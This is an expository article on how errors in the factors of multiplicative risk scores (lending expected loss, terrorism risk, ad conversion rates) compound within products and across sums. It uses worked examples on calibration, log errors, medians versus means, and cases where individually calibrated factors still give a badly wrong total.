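# How errors in the parts of a multiplicative risk score carry into the total

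## What is a multiplicative risk score, and what does it mean for its parts to be calibrated?

A multiplicative risk score, or *product score*, is calculated by splitting a risk into parts, estimating each part separately and multiplying the estimates. The parts, called *factors*, are typically the probability of an event, the amount exposed to it and the *severity*, which is the size of the loss if the event happens. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) suggests that the method may have first been used to forecast floods on the Thames in the nineteenth century. Today banks use product scores to judge how much money to set aside for bad loans, government agencies use them to compare terrorist targets, and advertising platforms use them to choose which ad to show.

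### Three formulas in use

In lending, the product is the *expected loss*. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, explains the formula in *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005):

$$EL = PD \times EAD \times LGD$$

PD, the probability of default, is the average share of borrowers in a rating grade who default within a year. EAD, the exposure at default, is the amount a borrower would owe at default, including any unused credit the borrower is likely to draw before then. LGD, the loss given default, is the percentage of that amount the bank loses after recovering what it can, for example by selling collateral. For a borrower with a PD of 2%, an EAD of 200,000 and an LGD of 40%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 200,000 × 0.40 = 1,600. This is the average over many loans of the same kind. On any one of them,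 the bank will almost certainly lose either nothing or something near 80,000.

Accountants multiply the same three factors to calculate loan-loss provisions. According to *A Methodology to Measure Impacts of Scenarios Through Expected Credit Losses* (2026), this is the main method under both IFRS 9, the international accounting standard, and CECL, the American one. In this calculation, each factor has a value for each year of the loan's remaining life. Provisions under CECL cover losses over the whole life of a loan, while those under IFRS 9 cover only the next twelve months unless the borrower's credit risk has risen significantly.

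For terrorism, the usual formula is risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, which a training course by the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, describes as widely used. The words are loose, and RAND's *Estimating Terrorism Risk* gives them a precise meaning:

$$\text{Risk} = P(\text{attack}) \times P(\text{damage} \mid \text{attack}) \times E(\text{damage} \mid \text{attack that causes damage})$$

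The vertical bar means "given that", and *E* stands for the expected, or average, value. Threat is the probability that someone attacks a specific target in a specific way during a specific period. Vulnerability is the probability that such an attack does damage, and consequence is the average amount of damage when it does. With these definitions, the product is an expected number of deaths, injuries or dollars. Some scores with the same three labels don't measure an expected loss. FEMA's formula for distributing homeland security grants, for example, combines indexes of relative threat, vulnerability and consequence (Mitch, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2023, *Independent Review of the Homeland Security Grant Program Terrorism Risk Formula*).

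The same scheme fits floods better. In the National Research Council's version, the threat is how often the river reaches a given flow, the vulnerability covers how high the water then rises and whether the levee holds, and the consequence is the property loss from the resulting flood.

The shortest formula comes from online advertising. A platform wants to know the chance that showing an ad (an *impression*) leads to a *conversion*, such as a purchase. *MARCO* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes an approach that has been standard in the industry for more than a decade. One model estimates the click rate, another estimates the conversion rate after a click, and the platform multiplies the two. The product is a probability, with no severity factor.

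### Adding the products

A product score for one case is rarely the end of the calculation. With $p_i$ for the probability, $e_i$ for the exposure and $s_i$ for the severity in case $i$, the total is

$$T = \sum_i p_i \, e_i \, s_i$$

Under the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*, the part of its rulebook for banks that use their own risk estimates, a bank must multiply PD by LGD and by exposure for each loan not yet in default, add the results across its loans, and compare the total with the provisions it has made. Similarly, an advertising platform can add its conversion probabilities over a million impressions to get the expected number of conversions.

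RAND also proposes adding terrorism risks across targets and types of attack, with two cautions. First, deaths and dollars need separate totals, because combining them requires a judgement about what a life is worth. Second, simple addition assumes the risks are independent. Strictly, expected values add up whether or not the events are independent, so the problem is in the numbers being added. A successful nuclear attack on a city would change the expected damage at every other target within reach of the explosion, and estimating each target in isolation omits that effect.

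### Calibration on average and by score

Nobody can observe the probability that a particular loan will default, only whether it does, and a forecast of 2% is compatible with either outcome. More generally, RAND notes that a target may have exact, true values for threat, vulnerability and consequence, but analysts have to estimate them, which introduces error. Even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards commonly carry an uncertainty of a factor of 3 to 10, or more, according to the National Research Council.

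What analysts can do is compare many predictions with many outcomes. The simplest comparison is the *calibration ratio*:

$$\text{calibration ratio} = \frac{\text{average predicted value}}{\text{average observed value}}$$

Predictions with a ratio of 1 over all cases are *calibrated on average*. A ratio of 2 means that the predictions are twice as high as they should be. The ratio works for severities as well as probabilities. If a bank predicts an average loss rate of 40% on loans that default and then loses 50%, its ratio for that factor is 0.8.

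Different fields have different names for this ratio. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026), a paper on industrial recommender systems, calls it PCOC and reports a test value of 0.954 for one model, whose predicted total was therefore almost 5% below the observed total. Medical statisticians often invert the ratio. The guide *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* recommends either the ratio of observed to expected events or its inverse, so a value of 0.8 means the predictions are too low only if the expected count is the numerator.

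*Calibrated by score* is a stricter property. It requires each predicted value to be right on average among the cases that received it. ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* uses the standard example of a weather forecaster. Over a long run, it should rain on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

The table shows invented default probabilities from three models for the same ten loans, all to borrowers who are already behind on their payments.

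| Loan | Model A | Model B | Model C | Defaulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | no |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | yes |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | no |
| 8 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | no |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | no |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | no |
| **Sum** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3.0** | **3** |

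All three models predict three defaults, and three borrowers default, so every calibration ratio is 1. But Model A is wrong at both of its scores. Of the five loans it scored 0.5, two defaulted (40%), and of the five it scored 0.1, one did (20%). The medical-statistics paper *Calibration*, which ranks four levels of calibration from lax to strict, describes such risk estimates as too extreme, meaning too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. Model B is calibrated by score, since 40% of the loans it scored 0.4 and 20% of those it scored 0.2 defaulted. Model C, which gave every loan the same score, is also calibrated by score.

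The ten rows stand in for thousands of loans, because ten loans are far too few to establish any of this. Even if five independent loans each had a true default probability of exactly 0.4, exactly two of them would default only about 35% of the time.

Calibration by score implies calibration on average, because predictions that are right on average within every group of equal scores are also right on average across all groups together. The reverse is not true, as Model A shows. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call the weaker property "global balance" and point out that a modeller can easily achieve it by shifting all the predictions up or down until the predicted and observed totals agree, which does not make the individual scores right.

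How much calibration a total needs depends on what the analyst adds up. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, treats a set of predictions as calibrated when their sum equals the number of events that occur, and asks when such predictions also give the correct total gain or loss. If every default costs the same, a correct count is enough, and all three models in the table would do. If the costs differ, Höltgen shows that it is enough for the predictions to be calibrated within each group of cases that have the same stakes. The predictions in each group then add up to its true number of events, so multiplying their sum by the common cost gives the group's true loss, and adding these losses gives the total. Calibration by score is a different condition because it groups cases by prediction rather than by stakes.

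### Calibrated relative to what?

Models B and C are both calibrated by score even though they gave loan 1 different probabilities, 0.4 and 0.3. This is possible because calibration depends on the information a predictor uses. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give a more extreme example with two equally common types of case. The event has a 0.9 chance of happening in the first type and a 0.1 chance in the second. A predictor that ignores the type and always answers 1/2 is perfectly calibrated, since the event happens in half of the cases that receive that forecast, but its answer always differs from the event's actual chance by 0.4.

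Their decomposition of the Brier score shows where the loss sits. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0. For the constant forecast it is 0.25, which splits into

$$0.25 = \underbrace{0}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{0.16}_{\text{lost information}} + \underbrace{0.09}_{\text{remaining chance}}$$

The middle term is the squared distance between the forecast of 1/2 and the true chance, which is 0.4² = 0.16 for both types. The last term, 0.9 × 0.1, is the error that would remain even if the forecaster knew the type. Recalibration cannot remove the 0.16, because it replaces each score with a corrected one, and people who all have the score 1/2 would all get the same corrected score. Only a predictor that takes the type into account removes it. A test of calibration by score doesn't detect this error either, since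 the constant forecast passes it perfectly.

Whether this matters depends on how the forecast is used. ICLR Blogposts explains that calibrated probabilities support reliable estimates of average loss, while decisions about individual cases need a model that can tell the cases apart. A product score requires more of the forecast, because the analyst multiplies it in each case by other factors that may well differ between the two types.

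### Conditional probability and the chain rule

The second factor in each of the formulas above carries a condition: the conversion rate *after a click*, the chance of damage *given an attack*. The conditional probability P(B given A) is the probability of B among the cases in which A happens. From this definition follows the chain rule:

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \text{ given } A)$$

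For three events, the rule becomes P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B), and it extends in the same way to any number of events. The rule is exact whether or not the events are independent. P(B) can replace P(B given A) only when B is just as likely with A as without it.

Counts from the shopping site Taobao show how large the mistake can be. *Entire Space Multi-Task Model* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) reports logs with 8.95 billion impressions, 324 million clicks and 1.774 million conversions. The click rate is therefore 3.62%, and the conversion rate among clicks is 0.548%. Their product, 0.0198%, is the probability of a conversion over all impressions, and it correctly gives 1.774 million conversions. Someone who multiplied this overall probability by the click rate would predict about 64,000 conversions, too few by a factor of almost 28. P(conversion) already reflects how rare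 clicks are, so multiplying by the click rate counts that rarity twice. Similarly, a levee's chance of failing in an average year is small largely because high water is rare, so the frequency of high water should be multiplied by the chance of failure at that water level. Where A makes B less likely, the substitution makes the product too high.

The condition also determines which cases count when an analyst checks a factor. A click rate is checked over all impressions, but a conversion rate after a click is checked only over the impressions that someone clicked, about 4% of them in the Taobao data. Loss given default is likewise checked only over loans that defaulted. Separate forecasts for A and for B, however well calibrated, do not give P(B given A). *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* raises this problem for medicine, where a patient may have one risk estimate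 for each of several diseases. If the diseases tend to occur together, the estimates may not combine easily into a risk for the group of diseases.

### Dependence between factors and shared error

The factors of a product score can be linked in two ways, which are easy to confuse because people call both "correlation".

*Dependence between factors* means that the true factors vary together from case to case. In the Basel Committee's lending example, more borrowers default in an economic downturn, and the bank is also likely to lose more on each default because collateral may have fallen in value. Default probability and severity rise together, and would do so even if the bank knew both exactly. The National Research Council doubts that the factors are typically independent for terrorism, which is one reason it rejects calculating terrorism risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence.

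*Shared error* means that one mistake enters several estimates because they rest on the same data, model or expert. Suppose a bank uses a house-price index to estimate both how likely its borrowers are to default and how much it would recover from selling their homes. If prices have dropped since the index was last updated, the bank expects too few defaults and too much money from each sale, so its default probability and its loss given default are both too low. In the advertising model of Ma and colleagues, the click network and the conversion network deliberately use the same learned numerical descriptions of users and products, because clicked impressions are scarce and the conversion network would otherwise have little to learn from. But a misleading description of a product may then distort both factors.

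Dependence between the factors and shared error in their estimates can each occur without the other. A bank with a single loan has no variation across cases, so its factors can't be dependent, but its estimates of that loan's default probability and severity can still share an error. A bank that knows the exact default probability and severity of each loan makes no errors, though its riskier loans may also have larger losses. Its total will be right as long as it multiplies the two factors loan by loan. The chain rule doesn't protect against shared error, because it only guarantees that the correct factors for a case multiply to the correct product. If both estimates are too low, their product is too low by a larger proportion than either estimate.

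## How do errors combine when factors are multiplied, and when products are added?

### Errors within one product

For a single case, the calibration ratio of a factor is simply its estimate divided by its true value. Write $\hat{x}_i$ for the estimate, $x_i$ for the true value and $k_i$ for their ratio. The ratio for the whole product is then

$$\frac{\hat{x}_1 \hat{x}_2 \cdots \hat{x}_n}{x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n} = k_1 k_2 \cdots k_n$$

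so the calibration ratios multiply. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, give the example of two factors that are each 20% too high, whose product is 44% too high because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. With five such factors the product is 1.2⁵ = 2.49 times too high. Five factors that are each 20% too low give 0.8⁵ = 0.33, about a third of the right answer. Errors in opposite directions can cancel: a factor 25% too high and another 20% too low give 1.25 × 0.8 = 1. Over a set of differing cases, the average ratios may not multiply like this if the factors vary together from case to case.

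Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

$$\ln(k_1 k_2 \cdots k_n) = \ln k_1 + \ln k_2 + \dots + \ln k_n$$

Each term on the right is the *log error* of one factor. A factor that is 20% too high has a log error of 0.182. Five such errors add up to 0.912, and $e^{0.912}$ is again 2.49. On the log scale, over- and underestimates by the same ratio have equal size and opposite signs. An estimate that is twice the true value has a log error of +0.69 and one that is half the true value has −0.69, so they cancel.

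A given percentage error in any factor changes the product by the same percentage, but a given absolute error matters more in a smaller factor. In the earlier loan example, the expected loss was 1,600. If the bank overstates the loss given default of 40% by one percentage point, the expected loss rises to 1,640. The same overstatement of the 2% default probability raises it to 2,400. Small probabilities therefore need far more absolute precision than the other factors.

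### How widely the product scatters

An analyst usually doesn't know the errors, but may have an idea of their typical size. Suppose that each of $n$ log errors averages zero and has a standard deviation of $s$, and that every pair of errors has a correlation of $r$. The variance of their sum is the sum of the $n$ variances, each $s^2$, plus a covariance of $rs^2$ for each of the $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs:

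$$\text{variance} = ns^2 + n(n-1)\,rs^2 = n \times s^2 \times (1 + (n-1) \times r)$$

Suppose five factors each have $s = 0.5$ and their log errors follow a normal distribution. Each estimate then has a 90% chance of being between 1/2.3 and 2.3 times the true value, because $e^{1.645 \times 0.5} = 2.28$. The table gives the 90% range for the product.

| Correlation $r$ | Variance of the log error | Standard deviation | 90% range, either way |
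|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 1.12 | factor of 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 2.50 | 1.58 | factor of 13 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 1.94 | factor of 24 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 2.50 | factor of 61 |

When errors are independent, some cancel, so the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of factors. It grows in proportion to the number of factors if the errors have a correlation of 1, because none cancel. Positive correlation typically comes from shared error. Negative correlation reduces the standard deviation further, which is why MacGregor and Armstrong call it desirable. With five factors, a correlation of −0.25 between every pair would bring the variance to zero, though real scores probably don't have errors like this.

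Slob (1994), in *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models*, points out that products with lognormal uncertainties, meaning normally distributed on the log scale, are very common in risk assessment and can be analysed with a desk calculator, without computer simulation.

The table also shows why cautious estimates compound. If an analyst enters the 95th percentile for each of the five factors to be safe, the result is 61 times the median product. If the errors are independent, the true product has only about a 1 in 8,500 chance of being that high, so an analyst who wanted the 95th percentile of the product has ended up near the 99.99th. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) describes how, for independent inputs in general, combining upper percentiles of the inputs gives a still higher percentile of the product. *Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models*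 (Rai and Krewski, 1998) notes a trend away from single, often conservative, estimates and towards methods that produce a distribution of possible risks.

Those distributions are often too narrow, because $s$ is an estimate and is often too small. Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, in *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for NASA's risk analysts, warn that experts who try to give the 5th and 95th percentiles of a failure rate tend to give values closer to the 25th and 75th. If that happened with all five factors here, the real $s$ would be 1.22 instead of 0.5. Even with independent errors, the 90% range of the product would then be a factor of 89 either way instead of 6.3.

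### The exact variance and the usual shortcut

Many analysts work with percentages instead of logarithms. To find the percentage uncertainty of a product, they usually square the percentage uncertainties of its factors, add the squares and take the square root. This *first-order* rule includes the effect of each error on its own but ignores the effect of errors multiplied by each other.

The statistician Leo Goodman worked out in 1960 what the rule leaves out. Write each of two factors as its mean plus a deviation, $x = X + \Delta x$ and $y = Y + \Delta y$. Then

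$$xy = XY + X\,\Delta y + Y\,\Delta x + \Delta x\,\Delta y$$

If $x$ and $y$ are independent, the three varying terms are uncorrelated with each other and their variances add:

$$V(xy) = X^2\,V(y) + Y^2\,V(x) + V(x)\,V(y)$$

The first-order rule drops the last term of the exact formula, so it always gives too small a variance when both factors vary. *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) shows that the exact formula holds without full independence, as long as the mean and variance of one factor stay the same whatever value the other takes. When the factors are correlated, the exact variance also includes terms for the covariance and higher moments, and the log formula above is usually easier to use.

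A convenient measure here is the *coefficient of variation* $c$, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For two factors, the omitted term is a fraction $1/(1/c_x^2 + 1/c_y^2)$ of the first-order variance. That is 2% if both coefficients are 0.2, and 50% if both are 1. Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, extended the result to any number of independent factors, for which

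$$c_{\text{product}}^2 = (1 + c_1^2)(1 + c_2^2)\cdots(1 + c_n^2) - 1$$

For five factors with equal coefficients, the two calculations compare as follows.

| Coefficient of variation of each factor | Product, first-order rule | Product, exact | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.43 | 22% |
| 1.0 | 2.24 | 5.57 | 60% |

Goodman's formula and the log formula agree where both apply. For a lognormal factor, $1 + c^2$ equals $e^{s^2}$, so multiplying the $1 + c^2$ terms is the same as adding the log variances $s^2$.

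Countries routinely use the shortcut when they report their greenhouse gas emissions. Their inventories are sums of products, such as the number of cows times the methane per cow, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) sets out how to calculate the uncertainty. It expresses an uncertainty as half the width of the 95% range, as a percentage of the estimate. The updated IPCC guidelines (2019) describe the first-order rule for products as reasonably accurate up to about 30%. The 2006 guidelines cite simulations in which the rule worked well for uncertainties below about 100% and increasingly underestimated them above that. The suggested correction multiplies the calculated uncertainty by 1.06 at 100% and by 1.69 at 230%.

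Large uncertainties are also lopsided. If an emissions estimate has a calculated uncertainty of ±100%, a normal distribution would give about a 2% chance that emissions are negative. The IPCC recommends a lognormal distribution for such cases, which changes the range to −65% to +126%.

### Medians and means

That asymmetry creates a bias even when nobody has made a systematic mistake. Suppose each factor's estimate is a median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it, and the log errors are normal. The medians then add correctly on the log scale, so the product of the medians is the median of the true product.

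The mean is higher. In the example with five independent factors, if the median product is 1, the 90% range runs from 0.16 to 6.3. The upper end is 5.3 above the median and the lower end only 0.84 below it, so high values pull the average up more than low values pull it down. For a lognormal quantity whose logarithm has variance $\sigma^2$,

$$\text{mean} = \text{median} \times e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is 1.25, and the mean is $e^{0.625} = 1.87$ times the median. Each factor raises this ratio by only 13% ($e^{0.125} = 1.13$), a difference that an analyst could easily overlook.

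An expected loss is a mean, so a bank that multiplies medians will set aside too little, by 46% in this example. Multiplying means instead gives the correct expected loss if the errors are independent, because the mean of a product of independent quantities equals the product of their means. If the log errors have a correlation of 0.5, the mean of the product is 6.5 times the median, but multiplying the factors' means gives only 1.87 times the median. *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis* (Collier and Reistle, 2024) reports a NASA example with two factors and a fully shared error, in which the mean of the product was 0.026 and multiplying the two means gave 0.010.

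To estimate how much sediment a river carries, hydrologists often fit a straight line to the logarithms of the measurements and then convert the predictions back to ordinary units. According to *Estimating constituent loads* (1989), this conversion can understate the load by as much as 50%, and some of the recommended corrections can increase the bias.

It therefore matters whether a single number from an expert or a database is a mean or a median. Britton and colleagues interpret a reported failure rate of 50 per million hours in several ways. If 50 is the median, the mean is 62 when the 95th percentile is three times the median, and 122 when it is nine times the median. If 50 is the mean, the same increase in uncertainty lowers the median from 40 to 20. In their invented comparison of two spacecraft designs, the choice of interpretation changed which design looked safer. They recommend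 treating the number as a median by default, partly because experts who are used to symmetric distributions don't realise how much the mean and median can differ. This is a convention, though, and a number calculated as failures divided by operating hours is closer to a mean.

The direction of the bias also depends on whether the true values scatter around the estimates, as in the calculations so far, or the estimates scatter around the true values, as repeated noisy measurements do. In the second case, if the estimates are too high as often as they are too low, the estimated product averages 1.87 times the true product. An analyst who knows only that the log errors average zero can't tell which correction to make.

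### Adding the products

Let $y_j$ be the true product for case $j$ and $\delta_j$ its relative error, so that the estimate is $y_j(1 + \delta_j)$. Adding over all cases and dividing by the true total $T$ gives

$$\frac{\hat{T} - T}{T} = \sum_j w_j\,\delta_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{y_j}{T}$$

A relative error in one case changes the total in proportion to that case's share of it. A 10% error in a case that makes up 90% of the total changes the total by 9%, while an estimate that is double the true value changes the total by only 1% if the case makes up 1% of it.

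If the relative errors average zero, are independent and have the same standard deviation $u$, then the standard deviation of the total's relative error is $u\sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}$. For $N$ cases of equal size, that is $u/\sqrt{N}$. If each product is uncertain by 100%, the total is uncertain by 10% with a hundred cases and by 1% with ten thousand. The total is this precise only if no case makes up a large share of it. If one case accounts for half of the total, its error alone makes the total uncertain by 50%, however many small cases make up the other half.

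Errors common to all cases behave differently. If a bank uses one loss given default for all its loans and that figure is 20% too high, every product is 20% too high and so is the total, whether the bank has ten loans or ten million. When each product has both a common error with standard deviation $u_c$ and an independent error of its own with standard deviation $u$, the relative variance of a total over equal cases is approximately

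$$u_c^2 + \frac{u^2}{N}$$

With a common error of 20% and individual errors of 100%, the uncertainty of the total is 22% for a hundred cases and 20.02% for ten thousand, and it never falls below 20%. Even a correlation of only 0.04 between the errors of any two cases leaves a fifth of the single-case uncertainty in the total, however many cases are added, because $\sqrt{0.04} = 0.2$.

The IPCC's worked example, methane from dairy cow manure, has both shared and separate errors. It adds three products, one for each way of handling manure. All three use the same herd size (uncertain by 3%), excretion rate (20%) and animal weight (4%), but each has its own share of the manure (20%) and its own methane factor (30%). The first-order rule gives ±41.5% for each product.

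| Manure system | Methane (thousand tonnes) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Pasture | 0.09 | ±41.5% |
| Slurry | 4.61 | ±41.5% |
| Solid storage | 0.82 | ±41.5% |
| **Total, treating the products as independent** | **5.53** | **±35.2%** |

If the three products were equally large, independent errors would have reduced the uncertainty to 24%. Because slurry makes up 83% of the total, treating the errors as independent reduces it only to 35.2%. That figure is still too low, since the products share three of their inputs. Counting the shared inputs once, at 20.6%, and treating only the remaining errors as independent gives 36.8%. The IPCC's simulation, which kept the shared inputs together but treated the manure shares as independent, gave 37.2%. Ignoring the shared inputs makes little difference here because one product dominates. With hundreds of equally large products, the uncertainty calculated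 that way would approach zero, while the true uncertainty would level off at about 21%.

Averaging removes only scatter around the mean, so it doesn't correct the bias from using medians either. A bank that adds up a million products of medians, each with the five independent errors of the earlier example, gets a very stable total that is 46% too low.

### A distorted probability scale

Some errors depend on the size of the quantity being estimated. MacGregor and Armstrong expect people who lack a good sense of a quantity to guess too low when it is very large and too high when it is very small, such as a chance of one in 10 million. A simple model of this is a predictor that reports $p^g$ when the true probability is $p$. The reports are right when $g = 1$. When $g$ is below 1, the scale is compressed and every probability between 0 and 1 is reported too high. When $g$ is above 1, every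 one is reported too low.

The log error of such a report is $(g - 1)\ln p$, so it grows as the event becomes rarer. For $g = 0.8$, a probability of 0.5 is reported 15% too high, one of 0.01 at 2.5 times its true value, and one of 0.0001 at 6.3 times. Britton and colleagues remark that when something seems twice as big it may really be eight times as big, which would correspond to $g = 1/3$. At that value, a predictor would report a chance of 1 in 1,000 as 1 in 10. A single comparison can't establish the shape of the whole curve, so this example only illustrates how strong the effect might be.

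When a predictor distorts several probabilities in the same way, the product has the same distortion:

$$p_1^g \times p_2^g \times \cdots \times p_n^g = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^g$$

The errors all have the same sign, so they don't cancel. If two steps each have a true probability of 0.01, then at $g = 0.8$ each estimate is 2.5 times too high and their product is 6.3 times too high. The predictor would make the same error if it estimated the combined probability of 0.0001 directly. Splitting an event into more likely steps therefore doesn't reduce this kind of error unless $g$ is closer to 1 for the steps than for the whole event.

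In a sum, the distortion also shifts weight from common events to rare ones. Suppose 1,000 cases have a probability of 0.001 each and 10 cases have a probability of 0.1 each, all with the same severity. Each group should produce one event on average. At $g = 0.8$ the predicted numbers are 3.98 and 1.58, so the total is 2.8 times too high and the rare group accounts for 72% of it instead of half. Dividing every prediction by 2.8 corrects the total but leaves the rare group's share unchanged. The predictions are then calibrated on average but not at each score, so the total will be wrong again when the mix of rare and common cases changes.

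## When do calibrated factors still give a badly wrong total?

Even if both factors of a product score are calibrated by score, the total can be many times too low or too high when the errors in one factor depend on the size of the other. A calibration test checks one factor at a time, so it doesn't detect this dependence.

### The average of a product

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ are two quantities that vary from case to case, for example the true probability of an event and its true severity. Averaging Goodman's expansion of a product from the previous section removes the terms with a single deviation, because deviations average zero. What remains is the product of the two means and the average product of the deviations, which is the covariance:

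$$E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + \text{Cov}(X, Y)$$

If $X$ tends to be high where $Y$ is high, their covariance is positive, and multiplying their averages gives too low a result. If the covariance is negative, the result is too high.

Dividing by $E[X]E[Y]$ shows how large the gap can be. With $\rho$ for the correlation and $c$ for the coefficient of variation,

$$\frac{E[XY]}{E[X]E[Y]} = 1 + \rho\,c_X\,c_Y$$

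If the correlation and both coefficients of variation are 0.5, the true average is 1.125 times the product of the averages, a small error for most risk assessments. If the correlation stays at 0.5 but both coefficients are 10, the true average is 51 times the product. The gap is therefore serious mainly when a few cases have far higher probabilities and severities than the rest.

### The two terms of the error

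Analysts usually multiply the factors case by case. This would give the right total if each factor were exactly right in every case, but a calibrated factor only has to be right on average across cases given the same estimate.

Let $A$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and let $L$ be the actual loss when it happens. The score for a case is $p \times s$, the predicted probability times the predicted severity. Adding and subtracting $As$ gives $AL - ps = A(L - s) + (A - p)s$, and averaging over all cases gives

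$$E[AL] - E[ps] = \underbrace{E[A(L - s)]}_{\text{severity error}} + \underbrace{E[(A - p)\,s]}_{\text{probability error}}$$

Only cases where the event happened contribute to the first term, because $A$ is 0 in all others. The term is zero if the predicted severities are right on average over those cases. Analysts check severities over the same cases, so ordinary calibration of the severity model is enough to make the term zero.

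The second term weights each probability error by the predicted severity. If $p$ is calibrated on average, the unweighted errors add up to zero, but the weighted errors may not. For example, predicting one event too few among cases with a predicted severity of 10,000 is not offset by predicting one too many among cases with a predicted severity of 10.

Calibration by score helps only partly. Among the cases that received the same $p$, the errors $A - p$ then average zero, so they cancel if all these cases also have the same $s$. If $s$ varies among them, the second term equals

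$$E[(A - p)\,s] = E\big[\text{Cov}(A, s \mid p)\big]$$

This is the covariance between the event and the predicted severity among cases with equal $p$, averaged over all values of $p$. It is large when the predicted severity helps predict the event beyond what the probability model already captures.

### A total 76 times too low

Suppose 99% of cases are ordinary, with a 0.001 chance of the event and a loss of 10 if it happens. The other 1% are severe, with a 0.5 chance of the event and a loss of 10,000 if it happens. The probability model doesn't distinguish the two groups, so it gives every case the average probability, 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.00599. The severity model does distinguish them, and predicts a loss of 10 for ordinary cases and 10,000 for severe ones.

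Both models are calibrated by score. The event happens in 0.599% of the cases with a predicted probability of 0.00599, and every predicted loss is exactly right. For 100,000 cases, the expected results are as follows.

| | Ordinary | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Actual events | 99 | 500 | 599 |
| Predicted events | 593 | 6 | 599 |
| Actual loss | 990 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,990 |
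| Predicted loss | 5,930 | 59,900 | 65,830 |

The average predicted loss is 0.66 per case and the true average is 50.01, so the predicted total is 76 times too low. The predicted number of events is correct, but 593 of the 599 predicted events are in the group where an event causes almost no loss.

The severity term of the error is zero. The probability term is

$$0.99 \times (0.001 - 0.00599) \times 10 + 0.01 \times (0.5 - 0.00599) \times 10{,}000 = -0.05 + 49.40 = 49.35$$

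which is the whole gap between 50.01 and 0.66.

The estimate can also be too high. If the ordinary cases lost 10,000 and the rare ones 10, the same probability model would give an average of 59.3, about six times the true average of 9.95.

### Using an average loss over events

A less informative severity model would have given the right total. The average loss over the 599 events is 5,000,990 / 599 = 8,349, so a model that predicts 8,349 for every case is also calibrated by score. Because $s$ is then the same for every case, the probability term becomes $s \times E[A - p]$, which is zero whenever $p$ is calibrated on average.

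The next table shows the average predicted loss per case for each combination of models. All of them are calibrated by score.

| Probability model | Severity model | Ordinary case | Severe case | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By group | By group | 0.01 | 5,000 | 50.01 |
| By group | 8,349 for all | 8.35 | 4,174 | 50.01 |
| 0.00599 for all | 8,349 for all | 50.01 | 50.01 | 50.01 |
| 0.00599 for all | By group | 0.06 | 59.90 | 0.66 |

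If every group is given the same probability, 0.00599, replacing the average loss with each group's exact loss makes the total 76 times too low. A bank or insurer that improved only its severity model could therefore get a much worse total.

But using the average loss corrects only the total. If the probability is also uniform, ordinary cases score about 5,000 times too high and severe cases 100 times too low. Even with the right probability for each group, ordinary cases score 835 times too high and severe cases 17% too low.

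The repaired total also depends on the mix of cases. If the severe group grows from 1% to 2% of cases, the true average loss rises to 100.01. Multiplying the group-specific probabilities by 8,349 gives 91.67, which is 8% too low. With the uniform probability, the score stays at 50.01, half the true value.

The limitation applies to any single number that stands for several groups. Shen and colleagues prove it for advertising, where a model may be unable to distinguish people who click on an ad with different intentions. The best single conversion rate is the average over these intentions. This average is calibrated for the clicks as a whole, but if the intentions all have different rates, it can match the true rate for at most one of them.

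### Averages over events and over cases

The repair works only if the average is over events. Ordinary cases make up only 17% of the events but 99% of the cases, so the average severity over all cases in the example is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 109.9. Multiplying this by 0.00599 gives 0.66 again.

Insurers face the same choice when they multiply the number of claims per policy by the size of a claim. *Severity estimation in dependent collective risk models* (Blier-Wong, 2026) shows that the expected total is the mean number of claims times the mean size of an observed claim, even when the number and size of claims are dependent. This works because pooling observed claims weights each policy by its number of claims, so a policy with two claims counts twice and a policy without claims doesn't count.

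Five simulated policies from the paper illustrate the difference. Two have no claims, one has a claim of 17.96, one has claims of 18.50 and 94.51, and one has claims of 67.71 and 94.44. The five claims average 58.62. The policies average one claim each, so multiplying the number of claims per policy by the average claim gives 58.62, the correct average loss per policy. Averaging the claims within each policy first and then averaging the three results would give 51.85, which is 12% too low.

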